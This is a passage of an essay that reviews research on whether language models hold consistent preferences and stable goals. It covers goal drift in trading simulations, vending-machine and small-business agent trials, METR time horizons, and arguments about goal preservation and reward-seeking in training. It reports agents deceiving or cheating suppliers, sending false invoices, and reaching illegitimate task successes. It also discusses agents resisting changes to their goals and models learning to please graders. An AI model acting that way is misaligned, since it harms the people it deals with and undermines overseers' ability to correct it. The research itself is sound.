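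GPT-4o was perfectly consistent when it had the neutral option, so this isn't evidence that it answers at random. It does suggest that the ranking of countries depended on the form of the question. A person who had to name a favourite among identical cups might always point to the one on the left without preferring it.

Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied whether the possible answers were listed in ascending or descending order, and whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, which is the standard deviation between the real answers of 15 countries. In a simulated hiring task, asking for reasons before a rating significantly changed three of the six cultural preferences measured. They ran these experiments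 on the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

These results can be reconciled with the stable rankings in *Utility Engineering*. Many pairs in its list of 500 outcomes, such as an asteroid impact and a kayak, are so far apart in a model's preferences that a small shift won't reverse them. The same shift can easily change a rating on a four-point scale, or the choice between two nearly equal options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that the order of a model's preferences is relatively stable but their strength is not, and that the instability affects choices only when the model is close to indifferent.

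Khan and colleagues didn't compare small models with large ones, so their experiments don't show whether sensitivity to format declines with capability.

### Consistent preferences that motivate nothing

More recent models also rank outcomes consistently when they have to choose. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) estimated how seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, rank outcomes. The estimated rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

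They then tried to use these preferences as incentives. They asked the models for essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations, and told them that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if their piece won a competition. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome the model had ranked high and one with an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of AI judges compared the two pieces without knowing which version of the prompt had produced each.

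| What the researchers compared | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked highly, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to try hard, against no plea | 76.8% |
| A "world-class" writer, against a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges detected the difference. Harmful outcomes made the work worse, so the models weren't simply ignoring what the sponsor would pay for. They may have doubted that the sponsor existed, but the harmful sponsor was equally fictional and still affected their work.

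A preference is a goal only if it steers behaviour, and these preferences didn't do so in any of the four kinds of work. A model's answers to forced choices can therefore become more orderly as it gets larger without its goals becoming more stable.

Other studies from 2026 find inconsistencies in models' preferences. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar in which models that preferred A to B often failed to prefer an improved version of A to B. This happened at every level of capability. They also cite Trhlik and colleagues, who found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) mentions another study that found only moderate coherence between what models choose and what they say they prefer.

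### Why the measures disagree

Researchers have used "coherence" for several different properties, and a model can have one without the others.

| Study | What it measures | What happens as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Hägele and colleagues | Share of error that comes from inconsistency | Falls on easy questions; level or rising on the hardest, for most families |
| Graham and colleagues, on the same data | How often answers to one question differ | Falls |
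| Mazeika and colleagues | How well one ranking explains forced choices | Rises |
| Khan and colleagues | How far answers move with the format | No comparison by size |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Whether a preferred outcome improves the work | No effect in any of seven models |

Most of the apparent conflict over whether larger models are more consistent comes from measuring inconsistency as a share of total error. There is a real disagreement about whether a model's stated preferences tell us what it is trying to do, and showing that those preferences fit a single ranking better can't settle it.

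Ambiguous questions add to the confusion, because a model may give different answers if it reads a question differently each time. Graham and colleagues tried to avoid this in an experiment of their own. They wrote 175 clear questions on which a sensible person would be unlikely to be indifferent, such as whether it is all right to drive after four beers. They put each question 20 times to 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5. Another AI model then sorted the 20 answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. If a fraction pₖ of the answers falls into group k, the spread is

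H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy H is zero if all 20 answers are compatible. It is ln 2, or 0.69, if they split evenly between two positions, and about 0.20 if one answer contradicts the other 19. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of positions.

The 16 models averaged 1.06 positions per question, a spread of 0.06. Each model held a single position on between 71 and 94 per cent of the questions. Graham and colleagues don't claim this proves that the models are coherent. They chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse, and developers often deliberately train models to give particular answers to such questions.

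### Are neural networks as stable as Loosemore predicted?

A language model is more like Loosemore's web of weak constraints than a goal stack. Its billions of numerical weights jointly determine each word, and no list of goals controls them. The resemblance is only partial, because a language model calculates each word in a fixed series of steps, whereas the parts of Loosemore's design keep adjusting to one another until they settle. Engineers also choose the motives in Loosemore's design, while a language model's dispositions come from training on examples.

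Loosemore would expect such a system to be very steady in its broad motives, even if it wavered between nearly equal options. Ordinary commercial models fit that description fairly well. They rarely contradict themselves about drink-driving, but the form of a survey question can affect their answer.

The results on long reasoning fit less well. If a system tends to settle into the same state from many starting points, small differences between attempts should fade as it continues. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent when models reasoned for longer. They argue that a language model is naturally a dynamical system, in which each step sets the starting point for the next, so small variations can build up unless something corrects them. They also argue that only a tiny proportion of dynamical systems pursue a fixed goal. The critic on LessWrong pointed out that the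 proportion that produce grammatical English is just as small, and training achieves that anyway. One of the researchers agreed, and said that developers have to work hard for almost any useful property. On that view, stability depends on training, and having a large number of parts isn't enough to produce it.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, provides a more direct test. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in many unrelated areas. Graham and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1. Before fine-tuning, the model gave compatible answers all 20 times they asked who it was. Afterwards, it gave five incompatible kinds of answer. Its average spread over the 175 questions was 0.89, or about 2.4 positions per question.

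In arguing for stability, Loosemore assumed that faults would be independent, so that a few reversed constraints couldn't outweigh the rest. But here, one narrow set of examples disturbed the model's behaviour on many subjects at once. The model also didn't settle into a consistently bad character. Some of its answers expressed a desire for power, others described the same kind of behaviour as a way to make the world better, and others were the standard replies of a helpful assistant.

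Fine-tuning adjusts a network deliberately, whereas Loosemore had random damage in mind. But the consistent and inconsistent versions of GPT-4.1 have the same architecture, so architecture alone can't guarantee stable motives. The range of training examples may matter more. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on politically slanted answers about economics made it less consistent, and mixing in an equal number of harmless examples restored its consistency, though the researchers ran only a few trials of this kind.

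The fine-tuned models also show that some kinds of competence depend little on consistency. The insecure-code model scored 78 per cent on school mathematics, down from the original model's 94 per cent. But another version, trained on harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, scored 95 per cent. It often claimed to be the chancellor of Germany when users asked who it was, and it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when they asked who *they* were.

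## Do AI agents hold on to a goal through long tasks?

A model that gives the same answer in 20 separate conversations may still lose track of its goal in one conversation that goes on for days. Researchers call it goal drift when an agent's behaviour gradually departs from its assigned goal over a long task. To measure drift, they give an agent a goal, keep it working, and check whether its actions still serve that goal.

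### Trading under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each step represented a quarter of a year, when the agent received new prices and could trade. Some stocks suited the assigned goal and the rest suited the opposite one, so the researchers could judge the agent by its purchases instead of relying on its own account of its goal.

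The researchers then pressured the agent with emails from unhappy stakeholders, news of competitors doing better, and distracting technical questions. None of these was a direct order to change its goal. The most effective messages appealed to qualities that developers train into models, such as helpfulness. For example, one email argued that the agent could help pension funds by putting profits ahead of reducing emissions.

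The main score was

drift = share of the budget put into the right stocks without pressure − share with pressure

An agent that put 80 per cent into the right stocks when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure would score 0.2.

All four models drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. With profit as the goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. With emissions as the goal, all four scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal completely.

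The first set of scores may not measure goal loss. A fund manager whose stakeholders keep asking for lower emissions might reasonably conclude that the job has changed. If the agents reasoned this way, they were reinterpreting a loosely worded instruction. The more capable models responded more strongly to the firmer wording, which fits this explanation.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then sell the polluting stocks and return to its real goal of cutting emissions. This resembles what happens in Wang's greenhouse, where a subgoal persists after it has served its purpose. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words), though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few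 of the old ones. In every model, failing to sell was more common than buying the wrong stocks.

Arike and colleagues investigated why agents drift from their goals. When they replaced the profit-chasing phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the amount of nonsense. They concluded that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this conclusion weren't statistically significant.

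### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also changed the score to reflect what the agent currently holds, so an agent that corrects itself can return to a score of zero.

Under the original pressure, every newer model showed little or no drift over 30 steps, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. In a later test, the newer models took over a portfolio that GPT-4o mini had already moved away from the assigned goal, along with the record of GPT-4o mini's decisions.

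| Test | Models that reliably followed the right goal | Models that had trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure for 30 steps | All the newer models | GPT-4o mini |
| Taking over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Taking over after a 32-step temporary goal had ended | GPT-5.1 | All the others |
| Working on after the researchers had rewritten the goal | The GPT and Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning |

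Many of the models that had trouble could identify the right goal. They invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited.

In the last test, by contrast, the models that failed were too stable. After the models had spent 15 steps maximising profits, the researchers edited the original instructions to make emissions the goal. Qwen3 and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that doesn't reason before answering kept maximising profits. The Soar pilots made a similar mistake when they kept fighting according to an outdated count.

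A smaller experiment, in which agents ranked emergency room patients, suggested that the effect of taking over from a drifting agent depends heavily on the setting. GPT-5.1 is also more than a year old, so these results probably understate how well the newest models would do.

### Drifting and coming back

The earlier calculation, with a 1 per cent chance of losing the goal at each step, assumed that the agent never got it back. On that assumption, it is still on task after 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time. Now suppose that an agent that has drifted has a 10 per cent chance of recovering at each step. In the long run, departures and returns must balance:

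share of time on task × 0.01 = share of time off task × 0.10

The agent is therefore on task for 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) of the time, or about 91 per cent.

| Chance of drifting per step | Chance of recovering per step | On task at step 100 | On task at step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 61% | 8% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| 1% | 20% | 95% | 95% |

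An agent that cannot recover its goal after drifting will eventually fail, even if its chance of drift is halved. If it can recover, the length of the task no longer matters, and doubling the chance of recovery helps as much as halving the chance of drift. An agent can therefore lose its goal fairly often and still be competent at long tasks, as long as it recovers the goal.

Returning to the goal after a lapse only helps if the agent can repair what it did in the meantime. Summer Yue's email agent started deleting messages, and remembering her instruction ten steps later would not have helped much. If any lapse ruins the task, the chance of getting through 100 steps is 37 per cent, however quickly the agent recovers. If only one lapse in five does permanent damage, the chance rises to about 83 per cent.

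The calculation also assumes that an agent's chance of recovery stays the same however long it has been off task. The trading experiments suggest that the chance falls over time, since models found it harder to return to their original goal after a 32-step temporary goal than after a 16-step one. If agents copy their own past behaviour, a lapse that isn't corrected early may become permanent.

### A simulated vending machine

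*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on a job made up of a great many easy steps. An agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to run a vending machine, and has to order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings. Each model got five runs of up to 2,000 messages. One person who hadn't seen the task before also played for five hours.

| | Average final worth | Worst run |
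|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | n/a |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the person on average, but in one run it sold nothing. In its best run, it tracked each product's daily sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends.

The bad runs usually began with a small mistake about deliveries. The agent assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of the supplier's delivery date, when they were due later that day. It tried to stock the machine, got an error, and looked for an explanation. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then emailed the FBI to report a financial crime when it found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action at one second's notice. In its worst run, o3-mini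 began describing its actions instead of using the proper commands, and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages.

In these cases, the agent abandoned its goal after forming a false belief. Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent also gives up when it believes success is impossible, which is sensible if the belief is true. A person would have waited a few hours and looked in the storeroom again.

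Running out of memory doesn't explain the failures. The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after filling this memory. Across models, the day the memory filled up was almost uncorrelated with the day sales stopped. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory.

Recovery was rare but possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed, and then wrote despairing stories about itself for more than 800 messages. It then noticed the date on an old delivery email, restocked the machine and started selling again.

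### The latest vending results

Andon Labs, which ran the original test, now uses a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, that lasts a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard with an average of $15,515 ± $1,074, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 ± $2,094. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones, but an average that high would be unlikely if the agent sold nothing in many of its runs.

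Newer models don't always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times the best model's average.

The newer models also misbehave differently. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An agent that cheats its suppliers for a better margin is still pursuing its goal of making money.

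### Businesses with real customers

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the model could find suppliers, handle requests and manage stock, but it lost money in the first phase because its mistakes added up and customers exploited its discounts. Anthropic reported that when an employee questioned the discount codes, the model agreed to abolish them but was offering them again within days. The customers' requests affected the model much as the emails did in the trading simulation, although nobody had designed them as a test.

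The model also recovered from a stranger lapse. It told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. When staff pointed out that it had no body, its responses became agitated. It then settled on the explanation that the episode was an April Fool's joke and went back to work.

The shop did better in the second phase, after its operators introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles. They made these changes together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the newer model.

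Agents do much worse when they have to invent a business. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none of them had any revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

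*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports the most recent test, which used some of the strongest public models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. Andon Labs' results page, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, lists one business that printed funeral programmes at short notice, made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

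Few human founders make a profit in three days either. Spending almost nothing may have been the best way to pursue the goal in that time. So these results are evidence of limited business skill, but only weak evidence of unstable goals.

### How long are the tasks that agents can finish?

METR's time horizons cover a wider range of models, though mostly on software tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that a year later METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

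The exact time horizons are uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent.

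Long tasks, as METR defines them, require an agent to keep track of where it is in the work. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task.

Success on a long task doesn't always mean that the agent pursued the intended goal. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR report from May 2026 in which reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

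### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's early results. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, then its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

where T is its 50 per cent horizon. This is the no-recovery case from the table above. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25 per cent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord thought the good fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them is fatal, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

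The model predicts that an agent's 80 per cent horizon will be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times its 50 per cent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is reasonably close. The prediction has been less accurate since. In METR's May 2026 report, the leading public models had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, which implies an 80 per cent horizon of nearly four hours, but the measured figure was about an hour and a half.

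In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had added a number k to the formula:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, while people had about 0.37. With k at 0.6, a 12-hour horizon implies an 80 per cent horizon of about 1.8 hours, much closer to what METR found. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the three values of k imply:

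| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical AI model (k = 0.6) | Human pattern (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1½ hours | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

So agents succeed more often on very long tasks than they would if they failed at a constant rate, though their success rate still falls faster than people's as tasks get longer. Ord warns that METR's formula fits the data slightly better and gives very different estimates for very short and very long tasks.

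A falling failure rate might mean that agents recover from mistakes, but it could also come from mixing easy tasks with hard ones. METR's results for GPT-5 support the second explanation. On tasks near the model's time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, six attempts at the same task would all have the same result only about 3 per cent of the time. Many failures therefore depend on the particular task, perhaps because it includes a step that the model can't do. Time horizons put an upper limit on how much harm goal drift can be doing, but they don't measure drift itself.

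### A list of goals outside the model

An agent that works for days relies on its scaffold to keep its goal in view. Most scaffolds run a loop something like this:

```
repeat until the task is finished:
    prompt = standing instructions + task list + notes + recent events
    action = the model's response to the prompt
    carry out the action and record the result
    if the record is too long, condense the older part
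```

The goal is in the model's input on every pass, so it can survive even though the model has no lasting memory of it. In effect, the agent has an explicit goal list and a flexible interpreter that determines what each item requires. This slightly resembles Loosemore's 2005 design, with the model's trained dispositions in place of the motivational system.

A written list can substitute for the agent's own recovery in the earlier calculation. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of drifting at each step and never notices by itself, but the scaffold puts it back on task every 20 steps. It will be on task about 91 per cent of the time, the same as an agent with a 10 per cent chance of recovering at each step. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes an extension of this idea, a shared task board that outlasts any one conversation, although its developers haven't yet measured how reliably its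 guarantees hold.

The list helps only if the model reads it and acts on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries of its vending business and never reread them. In the trading experiment, the models that ignored the rewritten goal had the new instruction in their context, along with 15 quarters of their own decisions in pursuit of the old goal, and they kept acting in line with those decisions. An agent's history can therefore act as a second record of its goal, and editing the list doesn't change that record.

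### Are vague goals read erratically?

Loosemore expected vague goals to make a goal-stack AI behave erratically. The instruction "Make as much money as possible" doesn't specify the means, and it led to some bizarre behaviour in 2025. Yet the best current models can follow nearly the same instruction for a simulated year with fairly consistent results. Loosemore could reply that money is an easy case because an agent can judge its success by its bank balance, while Waser found that "improve thyself" lacks such a criterion.

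Agents remain weaker when success is harder to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. But an agent can fall short of that standard even if it understands the assignment the same way every time.

In the trading experiments, vague wording made the agents easier to influence, but their behaviour was far from random. Menon and colleagues left out one sentence, which made clear that the agent had to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. Without it, GPT-5 mini did not follow the goal perfectly, but it consistently did once they put the sentence back. The pressure in the earlier experiment also pushed agents predictably towards whatever the emails asked for.

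Loosemore was right that a written goal can't determine how it is interpreted, but the model interpreting it can. Given the same instructions and the same kinds of discouraging email, GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal within 30 steps, while GPT-5.1 did not.

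## Would a capable system make its own goals stable?

Newer AI agents keep to their goals better than older ones, mostly because developers trained them differently and gave them better scaffolds. A sufficiently capable agent might also have reasons of its own to stop its goals from changing. An AI could then become competent while its goals were still unstable and later end up with stable ones, even if nobody intended it.

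### Gandhi and the pill

The standard illustration is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be killed, and he can predict that people would die if he took the pill, so he refuses. He would be delighted with the results after taking it, but he has to decide based on what he cares about beforehand.

An agent is more likely to achieve its current goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals. Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI, and Bostrom calls the resulting subgoal goal-content integrity. Bostrom considers it more basic than self-preservation for software, because a program that can copy itself doesn't need any particular copy to survive as long as something with the same goals does.

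Omohundro described goal preservation as a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to fill in forms. Likewise, an agent would protect its goals because it had worked out that doing so was useful, which isn't always the case.

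Whether a capable system would make its own goals stable depends largely on how far ahead those goals reach. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of permanently losing its goal at the end of each day, and could spend five days building a lock to prevent this. If it has 100 days for its project, it can expect about 63 days' work without the lock. With the lock, it has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its goal through the five days of building, followed by 95 secure days of work, for an expected total of about 90 days. If it has only ten days, it can expect 9.6 days' work without the lock and 4.8 with it. An agent that cares only about finishing this afternoon's job has very little reason to protect its goals.

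The argument is deductive, and it is sound if its assumptions hold. The assumptions are that the agent has a final goal about the future, chooses its actions by predicting their results, foresees the change to that goal and can prevent it.

### Reasons for an agent to change its own goals

Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. It might miss out on good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its word. If others could inspect its goals, it could make keeping its promises a final goal and show them the change. Others may also reward or punish it for the goals it has. Or it may already have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

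An agent might also delete part of its utility function to save the resources needed to store and consult it. Suppose that part covers a situation that has a one-in-a-million chance of arising, and having it would then be worth 1,000 units. Keeping it is worth 0.001 units on average. If storing and consulting it uses resources worth 0.01 units, the agent does better by its own standards if it deletes it.

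Bostrom also observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. A language model might have the same difficulty. Its goals, if it has any, aren't written down in one place, so it would have to find out what they were before it could tell whether a proposed change would alter them.

### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

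The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler raised a different objection in 2025. The argument for goal preservation relies on means-end rationality, which requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons one goal for another doesn't violate this requirement, because it pursues the old goal while it has it and the new one afterwards.

This timing objection works well against the claim that an agent whose goals change must be irrational. A woman who stops caring about stamps one morning hasn't made a mistake about how to get stamps.

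The objection is less effective against the Gandhi example, because swallowing the pill is an act he performs while he still opposes killing. If the pill takes an hour to work, then for that hour he opposes killing and has just done something he knew would lead to deaths. That looks like an ordinary failure to choose suitable means. The objection is strongest where the agent gives up the goal without first taking a step like this.

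How a machine makes decisions also matters more for predicting its behavior than whether a change of goal is irrational. Suppose a program uses its present utility function to score every available action, including edits to its own code. It will reject an edit that it expects to lead to worse results by that function, whether or not accepting the edit would be irrational. But a program that never considers protecting its goals won't protect them. So the argument survives the objection for the first type of machine, but the objection weakens the claim that every rational agent must be of that type.

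### Where would a fixed goal come from?

People who worry about AI often picture a machine with a fixed final goal that directs everything else it does. In 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist accepted on LessWrong that such a machine would resist changes to its goal, but asked why a machine would come to be built this way in the first place. Humans are the most capable agents we know of, and they aren't built this way.

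Rob Bensinger, who had earlier criticized Loosemore's 2012 article, replied that an agent needn't start with a fixed goal. He argued that some process, such as training or the agent's changes to itself, could gradually stabilize its goals, because an agent that consistently pursues the same goals tends to have more influence over the future. He compared an agent whose goals change to a group of agents with different goals competing for the same resources.

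His example is Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human-Alice and werewolf-Alice want very different things. Once human-Alice is strong enough, she will want to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Or the two of them could agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise between their goals. Both might prefer that to a month in which one keeps turning a switch on and the other keeps turning it off, which wastes effort much as a money pump does.

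Suppose human-Alice spends 29 days of a 30-day month building a house, and on the remaining night the werewolf destroys ten days' work.

| Arrangement | Progress on the house each month |
|---|---|
| Neither does anything about the other | 29 − 10 = 19 days |
| Human-Alice spends a day on chains, and they hold | 28 days |
| She spends a day on chains, and they break half the time | 23 days on average |
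| She spends two days filling a barn with things for the werewolf to smash instead | 27 days |

If the chains are reliable, human-Alice will use them, and the werewolf's goals will have no influence. If they often break, she does better to bargain with the werewolf. Either way, Alice's goals become more stable than before, but which goals she ends up with depends on which Alice had the power when they settled it, not on which is nicer.

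Bensinger also argued that an agent doesn't need a stable goal to make itself stable. Even if its goal changes from day to day, each day it wants to lock in whichever goal it has then.

That agreement may not be enough. Suppose that the agent's goal changes every day and a lock takes ten days to build. After the first day, the agent has little reason to finish the lock, which will probably protect some later goal. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of keeping its goal each day has about a 0.1 per cent chance of still having it after ten days. If the daily chance is 99 per cent, the ten-day chance is about 90 per cent. So an agent may need fairly stable goals before it can make them very stable. A more capable agent could start with less stable goals, because it could build the lock faster. If the job took an hour, even an agent whose goals changed every day could finish it.

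Bensinger's account is a conjecture about how capable agents will develop. It answers nostalgebraist by describing how an agent could arrive at a fixed goal, but it doesn't show that most agents will. Others in the discussion thought that a learning system would more naturally end up with many values that depend on the situation. They thought it might even have reason to adopt a new value if its existing ones gave no guidance in an unfamiliar area.

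### Habits that spread without a reward

Training could also make goals more stable even if the agent never thinks about its goals. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) explain how reinforcement learning can spread a habit it doesn't reward.

Suppose a model sometimes rereads its instructions before it answers. Its trainers reward only correct answers, and one round of training makes each correct answer 1.2 times as likely as before and each wrong one 0.7 times as likely.

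| Type of answer | Share before | Multiplied by | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, after rereading | 40% | 1.2 | 48% |
| Correct, without rereading | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong, after rereading | 10% | 0.7 | 7% |
| Wrong, without rereading | 30% | 0.7 | 21% |

The model reread its instructions in 50 per cent of its answers before this round and in 55 per cent afterwards. The habit spread because it tended to occur with correct answers, and it would have spread just as much if it had not helped cause them.

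In general, the change in the average level of a trait T is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the number by which training multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance measures how much answers with more of the trait gain probability, and in the example it is 0.05. The second term accounts for changes in a given answer's score during training. It is zero for any trait that an observer can read off the answer. Biologists use this formula, called the Price equation, to describe how traits spread by natural selection.

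The equation is a mathematical identity, so experiments need only test whether estimates based on it work in practice. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the model earned a reward only for the correct answer, whether or not that answer agreed with the hint. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the final test. The estimates closely tracked this change.

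The same reasoning suggests that training on tasks with hundreds of steps will make goals more stable. An agent that keeps returning to its assignment will probably succeed more often on such tasks, so the habit should spread. The habit makes hardly any difference on a one-line question, and training can't spread a habit that the model never shows. We also can't tell from the equation which habits correlate with success, and I only assumed in my example that rereading does.

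Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it in several training set-ups. They want to replace mostly verbal arguments about which traits training will favour with quantities that people on different sides can check.

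### One strategy for many tasks

A model could earn rewards by learning a separate trick for each kind of task or one strategy that works on all of them. One such strategy is to work out which answer the automated grader will score highly, then give that answer. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

*Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, uses a mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose each kind of task has its own trick, which takes 50 attempts to learn and works only on that kind, while learning to please the grader takes 800 attempts on tasks of any kind. With ten kinds of task, an AI can learn all the tricks in 500 attempts, before it learns to please the grader. With 100 kinds, learning all the tricks takes 5,000 attempts, but learning to please the grader still takes 800.

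The more elaborate model in *Physics of RL* allows skills to carry over partly from one task to another and lets the two approaches compete while both are improving. In the cases the post examines, reward-seeking wins once there are enough different tasks, even if it was very rare at the start, though more tasks are needed the rarer it was.

This conclusion follows from assumptions that the post calls unrealistic. One is that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help the model when it is thinking about the grader. The main result also requires reward-seeking to give an advantage on average, and to carry over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over very well but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favour general skills without giving a model one general goal.

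### Do models learn to please the grader?

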